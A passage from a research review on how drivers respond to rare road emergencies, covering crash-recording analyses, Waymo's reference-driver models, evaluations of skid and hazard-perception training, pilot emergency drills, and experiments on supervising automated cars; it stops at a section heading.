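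The recordings allow only a rough estimate of how many events come from misreading something in plain view. In 54% of Markkula's 264 events, the driver looked back at the road after looming had passed 0.2. In the other 46%, the driver was already watching, and most braked promptly, but 22 drivers (8% of all 264) took more than a second. Some who braked promptly may have misread earlier cues, so the share due to misreading could be well above 8%. It could also be lower, since drowsiness, poor visibility or daydreaming might explain some of the 22.

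These figures exclude drivers who never braked. Among the 323 events in the wider analysis, ten drivers neither braked nor steered, and all ten crashed. The researchers had already excluded 11 events in which the driver still had not looked back at the road by the time of the collision or closest approach. Drivers therefore rarely failed to respond at all to a visible hazard, at least in rear-end events. Rear-end crashes make up only about 30% of all crashes, and misreading the situation may matter more at junctions or when an oncoming car leaves its lane.

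### Timing a response from the first surprise

It is even harder to say when a hazard begins at a junction. Suppose a car approaches on a side road at a steady speed and fails to give way. The driver on the main road has seen it for several seconds, and it becomes a hazard only because it keeps going when it should have started to slow.

Engström and colleagues propose starting the clock at the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectations. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe one way to quantify this, known as *surprisal*:

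S = −log P(event)

With base-2 logarithms, an event scores 1 if the driver thought it had a 50% chance of happening, and about 10 if the driver thought the chance was one in a thousand. The same brake lights can therefore be much more surprising on an empty motorway than when the driver can see a queue ahead.

Estimating a driver's beliefs from old video is difficult, so Engström and colleagues used a simpler method for rear-end events. Two people marked the first surprising sign, T₁, and the moment when it should have been clear that a collision was likely, T₂. They set T₂ at the point where the angle of the car ahead was growing by 0.05 radians per second. The model then predicts response time from the interval between them:

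response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

The researchers estimate a and b from the recordings. The more slowly the evidence builds, the longer the gap between T₁ and T₂ and the slower the predicted response, even for a fully attentive driver.

In this account, drivers' past experience affects how they respond. Engström and colleagues suggest that American and French drivers might respond differently to the same conflict because they are used to different traffic. But the simple model has no term for a driver's experience, and they fitted it to only a few dozen SHRP 2 events. The choice of T₁ can also hide part of the effect of experience. If the people marking the video start timing only when a misleading cue gives way, a driver misled by that cue will seem to have responded quickly. To test whether routine driving slows responses, researchers need a starting point that doesn't depend on what the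 driver expected.

### A driver who never looks away

Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, uses this work to build a standard for judging its cars. Its reference model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such driver exists, because everybody sometimes looks away from the road.

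The model takes its response timing from ordinary people, so it can be used to estimate how much attention and sobriety alone would help them. Kusano and colleagues report that, in simulations of real fatal collisions that another road user had set off, the model removed 84% of the risk of serious injury. According to The Robot Report, it prevented 62% of the crashes. On these figures, attention and sobriety would make a very large difference without any special emergency training, whereas they should not help much if most drivers lack the skill for emergencies.

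The simulations probably exaggerate that difference. For each event, Waymo's researchers simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best outcome. A real driver has to choose without knowing how each will end. The simulated driver also starts from the speed and position of Waymo's automated car, as Waymo explains, so it benefits from any caution in how that car was driving before the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes staying out of conflicts from responding to them, and tests only the response. NIEON therefore can't show whether routine has led real drivers to approach hazards too fast or too close.

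### Choosing what to do under uncertainty

Avoiding a crash depends on the choice of manoeuvre as well as response timing. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to study how people make that choice when an oncoming car enters their lane. The car crossed at a steep, medium or shallow angle, with the same time to collision in each case. Most drivers escaped the steep incursion by steering towards the opposite lane and the shallow one by steering towards the shoulder. Most crashed in the medium case, where the car headed straight at them.

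Drivers took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to brake or steer after the other car began to move across. Swerving sooner is risky, even though these responses seem very slow. If the oncoming driver corrects the mistake, a person who has already moved into the opposite lane may cause the collision. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the same pattern in simulator and naturalistic data, where drivers notice the danger and then wait before acting.

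Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a computer model of this process. *Active inference* extends predictive processing to planning, so that a person chooses the actions likely to lead to expected and preferred outcomes. The simulated driver repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the other car's position and speed from its visual size and looming.
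2. It generates many possible paths for the other car, favouring those that follow the rules of the road.
3. It adds up surprise as its current plan looks less likely to end well.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best it finds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in rear-end emergencies and in Johnson's experiment. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a junction where another car turned right on a red light into the driver's path. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human medians in a Canadian simulator study. Like the people in that study, the model usually avoided a car that had first stopped at the line and often hit one that had not.

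The researchers then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the assumption that others follow the rules, the simulated driver reacted sooner at the junction and avoided nearly every collision. But it became far too cautious in ordinary traffic, because it had to allow for every car doing anything physically possible. This illustrates how an expectation that suits common conditions can cause a crash in rare ones.

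Too little time for planning also caused some of the crashes, in addition to the model's expectations. In the medium incursion, the model crashed in 82% of runs, but in 52% when it could evaluate ten times as many plans. Removing random variation from its predictions of the other car's path eliminated the crashes in that experiment, but predicting the path without that variation would be dangerous if the other driver turned back.

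The model shows that these mechanisms are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but it does not show that years of driving produced them. Schumann and colleagues wrote the traffic rules directly into the model, and a learner who had studied the highway code might have the same expectations. Waymo (2026) has since adopted the approach for a newer reference driver, ReD, which models the choice of manoeuvre as well as its timing.

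### Crash rates in the first years

New drivers crash most often in their first months of driving alone. Their crash rate falls steeply over those months and then more slowly for years. If routine driving mainly made people worse at avoiding crashes, the rate should rise with experience instead. Drivers also grow older over this period, but in the study that Grayson and Sexton cite, experience affected young drivers' accident risk much more than age did.

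This is strong evidence against the simple version of the claim, but a narrower version could still be true, because common situations account for most crashes. In an invented example, a new driver has 20 crashes per million miles in common situations and one in rare situations, and some years later has six and two. The overall rate has fallen by 62%, from 21 to eight, even though the rate in rare situations has doubled. To rule this out, researchers would need crash rates by type of event and driver experience, with enough rare events to show a trend.

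The early decline may also have several causes. New drivers may learn to spot hazards sooner, handle the car better, take fewer risks, or avoid roads they find difficult. Only some of these changes would help in an event unlike any they have experienced.

### Which events reach the recordings

Naturalistic studies record very few of the most severe crashes. At the national rate of one involvement in a fatal crash per 59 million miles, 40 million miles of driving would be expected to include fewer than one such involvement, and about 37 in police-reported crashes with non-fatal injuries. Conclusions about how people respond in severe crashes therefore rest mostly on near-crashes and minor collisions, where the circumstances may differ.

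The recordings also leave out drivers who handled a situation well, because a driver who eases off early never brakes hard enough for the event to count as a near-crash. This could make it seem that drivers wait for looming, since those who don't wait are missing from the data. Markkula and colleagues accept that this may affect their results to some extent, but they doubt that it explains them, because it would not account for why so many drivers braked soon after looming reached 0.2, or why the model successfully predicted results from simulators, where researchers record every response.

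Selection is a bigger obstacle to detecting habituation. Suppose drivers meet the same hazard 1,000 times on familiar roads and 1,000 times on unfamiliar ones. Habituation raises the chance of a late response from 2% to 4% on the familiar roads, and half of all late responses end in a crash. The familiar roads then produce 20 crashes and 20 near-crashes, and the unfamiliar roads produce ten of each. Because half of the recorded events are crashes on both kinds of road, comparing crashes with near-crashes would show no effect of familiarity, even though habituation had doubled the number of both.

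Researchers would also have to count the uneventful encounters. With continuous recordings, they could compare a driver's rate of crashes and near-crashes at junctions on a daily route with the same driver's rate at similar junctions on unfamiliar roads, adjusting for traffic, speed and where the driver was looking. A higher rate on the daily route would be evidence of habituation, especially if the rate rose with the number of times the driver had passed through a junction without incident.

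## Trials of driver training for rare events

If drivers cope badly with emergencies because they have never practised for them, training should reduce their crashes. Researchers can test this by training some drivers and not others, then comparing their crash records. Some courses have drivers practise emergency manoeuvres, such as controlling a skid, to help them respond once something has gone wrong. Others teach drivers to anticipate hazards so that they rarely need those manoeuvres.

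### Practising on slippery roads

Norway's driver training in the 1980s had two phases, and each included a course on night driving and another on slippery roads. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, measured how the courses affected accident risk. The first-phase courses made no difference. In the second phase, the night-driving course lowered the risk for a couple of years, but the slippery-road course raised it. Both effects appeared only among men.

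A slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles did no better. Christensen and Glad (1996) evaluated it in three ways. They first compared drivers who had taken the course with drivers who had not, and found significantly more accidents among those who had. That comparison could mislead if, for example, employers chose drivers with bad records for the course. So they also compared each group's risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry ones, which removes any general difference in how safely the two groups drive. Third, they used a statistical model with the course as one of several factors. The last two methods also showed an increase, but it was not statistically significant. Christensen and Glad were confident that the course did not reduce accidents, but unsure whether it did harm.

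Finland made a skid course compulsory for learners in 1990. Researchers there sent a questionnaire to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had qualified in 1989 and half in 1990. About three-quarters replied, reporting how much they had driven and any accidents between 6 and 18 months after getting their licences. The researchers found that the course had no effect on accidents on slippery roads for men or women. This is better evidence than most because the survey was very large and counted the type of accident that the course should prevent. Its main weakness is that the two groups qualified in different years, so a change in winter weather could have hidden an effect.

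### A random offer in Maryland

Some newer courses aim to show drivers how easily they can lose control, in the hope that they will slow down. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, studied one such 90-minute course at a driving school in Maryland. The course used a car with a hydraulic frame that took weight off the front or rear wheels, so the tyres lost their grip at only 10 to 20 mph in a dry car park. Instructors taught students to avoid skids by slowing down and by steering and braking gently, and put much less emphasis on recovering from them.

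Farmer and Wells offered the skid course free to 1,481 students, chosen at random from 2,976 students aged 16 and 17 who had finished the school's basic course. Only 234 completed it. Over the next two years or so, each group, those offered the course and those not, had 100 police-reported crashes. After adjustment for the length of follow-up, the crash rate in the group offered the course was 1.01 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.34).

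This result is weak evidence that the course does nothing, because so few students took it that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a large benefit. About 16% of the students who were offered the course completed it, and 1.4% of the others took it anyway. Even if the course had prevented every crash among those who took it, the relative crash rate would have been about 0.85, well inside the interval that Farmer and Wells reported.

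To estimate the effect on students who actually took the course, Farmer and Wells divided the difference in crash rates by the difference in take-up. With crashes measured per 100,000 days,

(8.695 − 8.618) / (0.158 − 0.014) ≈ 0.5

This is about 6% of the crash rate among students who received no offer. But the estimate is nearly useless because its confidence interval runs from an 85% reduction to more than seven times as many crashes. Students who completed the course had a crash rate about a quarter lower than students who declined it, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

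Farmer and Wells describe a similar experiment in Portland, Oregon, in 1991 that had higher take-up, with 622 of 1,018 students volunteering. There, high-school driving instructors recruited the students, who trained alongside others, and the schools provided transport.

A skid course may also do little because few crashes start with a skid, and knowing how a car slides doesn't help a driver notice that someone else has the right of way. The most common errors in the Maryland crash records were inattention (19%), failing to give way (13%), driving too fast for the conditions (10%) and following too closely (8%).

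Other practical courses have a similar record. *The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021) reviewed 82 publications. Most evaluations of courses with on-road lessons found no significant effect on safety or a harmful one, although some of the courses improved car handling. Simulator training had more promising results, and it lets learners experience situations too dangerous or rare to practise on the road. But most of the simulator studies were small, and their participants were not typical drivers.

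### Whether overconfidence explains the failures

The usual explanation for these results is overconfidence. A course improves drivers' skill a little but leaves them thinking it has improved a lot. They then drive faster on ice, or set out in weather they would once have avoided, and the added risk cancels or outweighs what they have learned. NHTSA considers this likely, and advises that advanced courses may raise teenagers' confidence more than their ability.

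A small increase in speed would cancel the benefit of better braking. Once the brakes are on, a car travels v²/2a before it stops, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. On ice, a driver who can slow at 1 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop from 30 mph. If a course teaches her to brake 10% harder, she needs only 82 metres. But if she also drives 5% faster, at 31.5 mph, she needs 90 metres again.

If overconfidence is the explanation, drivers should become more confident after a course, and crashes should rise where confidence does. The evaluations only partly fit these predictions.

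| Course | Confidence | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, slippery roads, second phase | Not part of the results | Higher among men |
| Norway, night driving, second phase | Not part of the results | Lower among men |
| Finland, compulsory skid course | Higher | No change on slippery roads |
| Maryland, skid avoidance | No higher | No clear change |

The most direct test comes from Finland, where researchers sent questionnaires to 1,300 new drivers just after they qualified and again six months to a year later. Drivers who had taken the skid course were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads than those who had qualified under the old system, yet they had no more accidents on slippery roads. Either the extra confidence was harmless, or it led to bolder driving that offset a real gain in skill. The researchers argued that high confidence isn't necessarily bad for safety,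 because safety depends on how drivers use their skills.

In Maryland, graduates of the skid course rated their confidence at 5.72 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.76 among students who had not been offered the course. However, the survey took place more than two years after the last graduates had trained, and fewer than a third of those invited gave usable answers. Any overconfidence in the first winter could have faded by then, or the course's emphasis on avoiding skids may have prevented it. Farmer and Wells cite a course in Israel, also about recognising risk, after which drivers saw more danger in speeding and wet roads than before.

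The increase in men's accidents in Norway fits the overconfidence account best. But if any extra course made young men feel like better drivers, the night-driving course should have raised their risk too, and it did not. Any overconfidence must therefore have come from something specific to practice on slippery roads, perhaps the satisfaction of mastering a skid. It is also unclear why the slippery-road course in the first phase did no harm.

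Training can also raise crash numbers without making anyone overconfident. A driver who is less afraid of ice may make more trips on it. Beanland and Huemmer also report that crashes among young women rose in Quebec after driver training became compulsory, because the policy encouraged them to get licences earlier. Overconfidence is a reasonable explanation for the Norwegian result, but no evaluation discussed here has followed the same drivers from greater confidence to riskier driving and then to more crashes.

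### Pilots and predictable emergencies

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers, while a driver might take one skid course in a lifetime, so studying pilots gives a better idea of what rehearsal can achieve. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented just as they had practised them, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways that differed from training.

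Casner pointed out that in most drills people know what is coming and when, so they practise the response without having to work out which emergency they are in. Drivers in braking experiments also come to expect an emergency once they have met one, and they respond sooner the next time. Geven said that recognising an emergency in its many forms is a skill people have to learn.

An experiment in a Dutch flight simulator tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots each made 14 short flights in an unfamiliar light aircraft to practise engine and rudder failures. Ten knew in advance what would fail and practised each type of failure in one long run. The other ten met the failures in a mixed order, with changes in timing and wind, and learned what had gone wrong only after their first attempt at each. All 20 then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost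 power and the rudder later became much less effective.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. During training, the group with predictable practice had generally identified the failures faster, so an instructor judging by performance in practice would have preferred predictable practice, even though it was the worse method.

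Varied practice did not make the pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another test, the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified a false airspeed reading, a fault that neither group had practised. The benefit seems to have come from a better understanding of how this aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, which the pilots could use in a new situation. The experiment had only ten people in each group and tested them straight after practice, so it can't show how large the benefit usually is or whether it lasts.

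Startle, the bodily and emotional jolt of a sudden threat, may be a problem in an emergency as well as surprise. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. They had 26 pilots fly eight simulated flights with events such as a lightning strike, a blank display and heavy cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly, but surprise had no significant association with their speed. These results are only suggestive because they are associations and rely on the pilots' own ratings after each flight. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States already include both startle and surprise in their framework for training pilots to recover from a loss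 of control.

Drivers have much less time than pilots. In the Dutch experiment, pilots who identified the failing engine in the final test took about 20 seconds on average, whereas a driver may have to brake within two seconds. Better understanding could help a driver with a trapped accelerator pedal, who has time to think. It is less likely to help when a car pulls out a short distance ahead, and having expected the car would help the driver more.

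### Learning where hazards could be hidden

Courses in hazard anticipation try to provide that expectation. One of the best-known is Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a computer-based course developed at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with nine road scenes. In one, the driver approaches a pedestrian crossing on a four-lane road, and cars in the left lane hide part of the crossing.

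The trainee first sees a diagram of the scene, then photographs from the driver's seat, a few seconds apart. She clicks wherever she would look if she were driving. The correct answer is the area in front of the leading car, where a pedestrian could be hidden. If she clicks there, she gets a congratulatory message and a red oval marks the place. If not, she goes through the sequence again. After a second miss, the red oval appears with an explanation of the danger.

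Early studies with eye-tracking cameras found that the course affected where people looked when driving a real car on the road. New drivers who had taken it looked at the right place for 64% of hazards, compared with 37% for untrained drivers. The improvement extended to situations unlike those in the training, which is important for any claim about rare events. But these studies were small, and none counted crashes.

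### The California trial

Thomas and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test at one of six licensing offices in California. Each office alternated weekly between giving all participants RAPT and giving them only its opening test, without feedback. This is less rigorous than randomly assigning each person, but the participants did not choose their group, and the two groups were similar.

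The trainees identified an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before training and 6.8 afterwards. The comparison group did not take the test a second time, so some of that gain could come from having seen the same scenes before.

Over the following year, RAPT had no significant overall effect on crashes, but its effect differed significantly by sex. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, while trained women had 10.7% more than untrained women, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The table shows crashes per 100 drivers in the first year.

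| Age | Male, untrained | Male, trained | Female, untrained | Female, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The reduction among male drivers came entirely from those aged 17 and 18. If the reduction is real, the course prevented roughly one crash in the first year for every 40 male drivers who took it, which is a large benefit for a course that NHTSA says takes only 30 to 45 minutes.

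A benefit found only among male drivers is more likely to be a fluke than an overall benefit would be, although Thomas and colleagues had planned from the start to compare the sexes. They also found no effect on traffic violations or on how soon drivers had their first crash. A later NHTSA project description calls the reduction among male drivers unexpectedly large given earlier studies, and says it is unclear why female drivers did not benefit.

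The most puzzling result is that RAPT scores were unrelated to crashes. If the course worked by teaching people to anticipate hazards, the trainees who improved most should have crashed least. A test with nine familiar scenes may measure anticipation poorly, whereas scores on Britain's official hazard perception test do predict collisions. Or the course may have made some young men more cautious without making them better at spotting hazards. The reduction in crashes may also have been due to chance.

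Even a real reduction would be weak evidence about very unusual events. The nine scenes involve hedges, hidden driveways, hill crests and vehicles that block the view, all of which are common on ordinary roads, although the hazards behind them seldom appear. RAPT teaches drivers to expect a pedestrian in front of a stopped car, but it has no exercise on a car coming the wrong way.

### Learning from other people's crashes

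To address drivers' lack of crash experience, the psychologist Mark Horswill and his colleagues built a six-session online course around more than a hundred video clips of real crashes. Horswill's rule of thumb is that a driver has one crash a decade, so experiencing that many would take about a thousand years, hence the title of their paper, *A thousand years of crash experience in three hours*.

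In a randomised trial with computer-based tests, people who took the course responded to hazards sooner, predicted them better and chose longer following distances. The course did not significantly affect their choice of speed or their willingness to pull into small gaps in traffic. It also did not significantly change how they rated their own skill and safety, so there was no sign of the overconfidence that people associate with skid courses. All of the trained drivers said their driving had improved, but having just spent several hours on the course may have inclined them to think so.

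Horswill, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *An online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking, speeding, and over-revving*, then tested whether the course changed everyday driving. They fitted new drivers' cars with GPS trackers and with dashcams triggered by sudden movements. After a month of ordinary driving, half the drivers took the course, and the researchers recorded everyone for another two months. Those who took the course braked hard less often, sped less and over-revved their engines less.

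The reduction in heavy braking is encouraging because a driver who anticipates a hazard can ease off early. But driving more slowly also reduces heavy braking, so the result doesn't show that the drivers had become better at noticing hazards. The drivers also knew they were being recorded, although this was true of both groups.

In Hertwig's gambling experiments, recent outcomes influenced people's choices most. If drivers trained with crash videos also give the most weight to recent experience, months of uneventful driving after the course could restore their old habits, so it matters how long the benefits last.

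### How long the benefits last

Most studies are too short to show whether training prepares drivers for rare events. Beanland and Huemmer found that nearly all evaluations of hazard training were small experiments, some with only ten people per group, and that most tested people immediately after training or a week later. NHTSA cites a review of 19 studies in which young drivers always improved after training, but none of the studies measured crashes.

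The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) reports a longer and much larger trial. Researchers randomly assigned 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State to hazard perception training that used RAPT scenes or to a control group. The learners took the same test up to three times.

| Time of test | Learners tested | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,437 | 38% | 39% |
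| Soon after training | 1,360 | 40% | 63% |
| About two months later | 210 | 43% | 58% |

The trained group kept most of its gain for two months. But only 210 learners took the last test, and they may have been the most motivated. The test was also identical each time and had no time limit, so some learners may have remembered the answers.

The effects on driving are harder to interpret. A phone app recorded the learners' trips, and the study's summary reports 17 fewer distraction events per 100 miles in the trained group than in the control group, but this figure compares how much the two groups changed. Before training, the trained group had about 12 more events than the control group, and by the National Academies' estimates it had about five fewer afterwards. The trained group started with fewer speeding events, and its speeding then fell by less than the control group's. Both initial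 differences shrank or reversed, which could happen by chance if the groups were unusually far apart at the start. The training had no significant effect on hard braking, which Horswill's course reduced.

In the same study, learners who did better on questions about rear-end collisions were less likely to be in the high-risk group, which had the most speeding, phone use and harsh manoeuvres. Scores on the other two topics, intersections and curves, did not predict who was in this group. The rear-end result was only just statistically significant, and the high-risk group had only 56 members. The National Academies say researchers still need to examine crashes in the first year of independent driving.

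The effects of some training may last longer. NHTSA's *Factors That Influence Effectiveness of Hazard Anticipation and Attention Maintenance Training*, which proposes a new trial, cites a study in which attention training changed behaviour for up to four months. This training teaches drivers not to look away from the road for more than two seconds at a time, so it may not prevent rear-end crashes that follow a shorter, badly timed glance, as many did in the SHRP 2 recordings.

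### Larger trials and their limits

NHTSA planned a trial that could have settled the doubts about the California result. The plan, *Hazard Perception and Distracted Driving Training Intervention for Teens Evaluation*, was to recruit 10,000 new drivers aged 16 to 19, 7,500 in Washington State and 2,500 in Michigan. Researchers would randomly assign each driver to RAPT or to a video about vehicle maintenance, then track their crashes and violations for six months.

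The trial's results do not appear to have been published. NHTSA started the project in August 2017 and expected to publish the results in late 2021. Its project record lists the trial as active, with an expected completion date of December 2024 but no actual completion date. When NHTSA later argued for its newer trial, it still cited the California study as the only evidence that hazard anticipation training reduces new drivers' crashes.

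Even 10,000 drivers might have been too few to detect a benefit. NHTSA calculated a 94% chance of detecting a 24% reduction in crashes, but it used the crash rate from California, where researchers followed drivers for a full year. If six months produced half as many crashes, the chance would fall to roughly 77%. A benefit limited to male drivers would be even harder to detect, because the overall reduction would be about half as large.

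Another trial in Washington State may provide better evidence. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Washington State Driving Intervention Research Study* is still active but no longer recruiting. The plan was to enrol 8,000 learners, give each of them one of four types of training, and use state crash records to follow them through 12 months of independent driving.

In its newer, much smaller trial, NHTSA (2025) proposed to recruit 168 people aged 18 and 19 who do not yet have a driver's licence. Some would take a short course in anticipation and attention on a smartphone-sized screen, others would take a placebo course, and all would then drive in a simulator on the same visit. The trial would also compare results by sex, socioeconomic background and appetite for risk. It should show whether the training works on a small screen, which would make it cheap to distribute,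 but it would not measure crashes or lasting effects.

The evidence on ordinary practice, the obvious alternative to a course, is mixed. Virginia Tech found that teenagers who practised more while they had learner's permits had 30% fewer crashes and near-crashes. But in the National Academies' study, each additional trip a learner took before the training was associated with about 0.5% higher odds of being in a higher-risk group. Neither study assigned the amount of practice at random, so other differences between the teenagers could explain either result.

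No crash trial of a realistic size can show whether training helps with rare events in particular. NHTSA calculated that a trial of 10,000 drivers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in all crashes. To detect the same reduction in a type that makes up one crash in twenty, researchers would need about 200,000 drivers. It would be more practical to copy the design of the pilot experiments by training drivers on one set of hazards, waiting several months, and then giving each driver a single unannounced emergency of a different kind in a simulator.

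## Experiments on taking over from automated driving

Training gives drivers extra practice for emergencies, whereas automation takes away much of the practice that they get in ordinary traffic. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem decades before cars could steer themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, but researchers now apply the argument to drivers. It has four premises:

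1. Designers automate whatever they can specify. The operator gets the tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate, including most abnormal conditions.
2. Skills fade when people don't use them. An operator who could once bring a process smoothly to a new level may, after a long spell of only watching, overshoot and set it swinging back and forth.
3. Good decisions depend on an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, and this takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it.
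4. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

When someone has to take over from automation, something has usually gone wrong, so the task is harder than normal. The operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but automation has weakened her skills and left her in a situation she does not yet understand.

Some of Bainbridge's premises could hold in a car even if others fail. Drivers who use automation on motorways still drive themselves elsewhere, which may preserve their skill. But a driver may have only seconds to work out what is happening, while a plant operator often has minutes. The premise about watching matters most for supervised automation, and the time needed to regain awareness of the road matters more for conditional automation.

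### Watching a car that drives well

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of supervised automation on a rural test track near Gothenburg. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* reports their three experiments, in which a total of 106 drivers used highly reliable but imperfect automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed the 76 drivers in the last two experiments in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

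Each of the 76 participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat was in control. For 30 minutes it followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The researchers had told participants to supervise throughout and explained that the automation could not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. Sixty had classroom training on these limits and the other 16 had written instructions. Participants who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder to watch the road. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

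Then the test car came over a crest, and an object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, became visible in the lane 206 metres ahead, about 11 seconds away. The lead car soon hid it again, then swerved around it when the test car was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. None of them braked, about half never began to steer, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel. With a sample this size, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%.

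After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. The table shows how many drivers in each group hit the object.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Object was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
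| Object was a bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |

Making drivers hold the wheel did not help, nor did it make them steer sooner. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest it might help in other emergencies, for instance if the car suddenly steered the wrong way and the driver resisted by reflex.

High-trust drivers noticed the object about as early as low-trust drivers but steered much later. Both groups first showed surprise, such as a changed expression or a stretched neck, about seven and a half seconds before they reached the object. The typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in that 0.8-second difference.

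In an analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. The drivers were looking at the object but did not understand that they had to respond to it.

This is the clearest case so far of a confident expectation causing a crash. The drivers were familiar with stationary cars and bags in the road, but they had never had their own car fail to respond to one. Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing. A driver who expects the car to brake or steer will accept more looming before intervening. They cite similar results for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. When it failed without warning, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control,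 who knew they had to brake themselves.

Drivers rated their trust in the car after they had either crashed or avoided the object, which weakens the evidence about trust. A driver who has just hit a bag may explain the crash by saying that she trusted the car. But steering times don't depend on memory, and among the drivers who avoided the object, those with high trust steered only slightly later than the rest. So trust alone doesn't distinguish the drivers who crashed from those who didn't.

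Earlier inattention may partly explain the crashes. Tivesten and colleagues found that about 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. Others had stared fixedly ahead or responded slowly to reminders. This somewhat supports Bainbridge's premise about watching, even though nearly everyone was looking at the road by the end.

All 76 drivers used automation, so the results can't show how many would have hit the object while driving themselves. The object did come as a surprise, since each driver met it only once, after half an hour in which nothing had gone wrong. People who own such a car may go hundreds of hours without a failure, so they could expect one even less.

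### Where the expectation comes from

The drivers in Gothenburg received a description of the automation's limits, then used it for half an hour without encountering any of them. They may have given too little weight to a rare failure, as people did with rare outcomes in Hertwig's gambling experiments. But Victor's team did not vary the length of the uneventful drive, so the drivers could also have trusted the automation from the start.

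Other experiments suggest that experience with a system shapes what drivers expect it to do. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, describe a simulator experiment by Itoh on adaptive cruise control. Drivers who had repeatedly seen the system slow down for a stopping car seemed to conclude that it would also brake for a car that had already stopped, which it could not do. Russell and colleagues also cite work by Beggiato and Krems, who gave people correct, incomplete or wrong descriptions of adaptive cruise control. As people used the system, their mistaken beliefs moved closer to how it actually worked. This is reassuring for everyday functions, but experience can only correct beliefs about situations that drivers encounter.

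Russell and colleagues ran an experiment for NHTSA with 96 drivers in Virginia. They modified a car so that they could vary how capable its steering was, and separately varied whether they overstated, understated or accurately described that capability to drivers. Participants drove on public roads, then did laps of a test track. On some laps, the researchers asked them to text or watch a video. About halfway through, each participant faced one of two emergencies. Either the car steered towards the edge of the road, or the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow one.

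In 13 cases the driver had done nothing after six seconds, and the experimenter stepped in. In nearly all the cases where drivers did not react in the usual way, they were paying attention. Several who did not brake for the slow vehicle said they wanted to see what the car would do. Waiting was reasonable in that event, because the cruise control could slow the car by itself, but it would have been a bad choice in Gothenburg.

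Drivers who had heard a more favourable description had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel just before the emergency. But neither the description nor the car's real capability significantly affected how soon they resolved the emergency. Changing what people say or do during routine supervision may therefore have little effect on how they respond to a failure.

The emergency changed drivers' behaviour slightly. The share of time they spent looking away from the road fell afterwards by about three percentage points, and by eight points when they were watching a video. The motivational theories predict that people will take more care after a scare, but these drivers' reported trust did not fall. Because the car rarely fails, few people will have many such scares.

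### When the car gives notice

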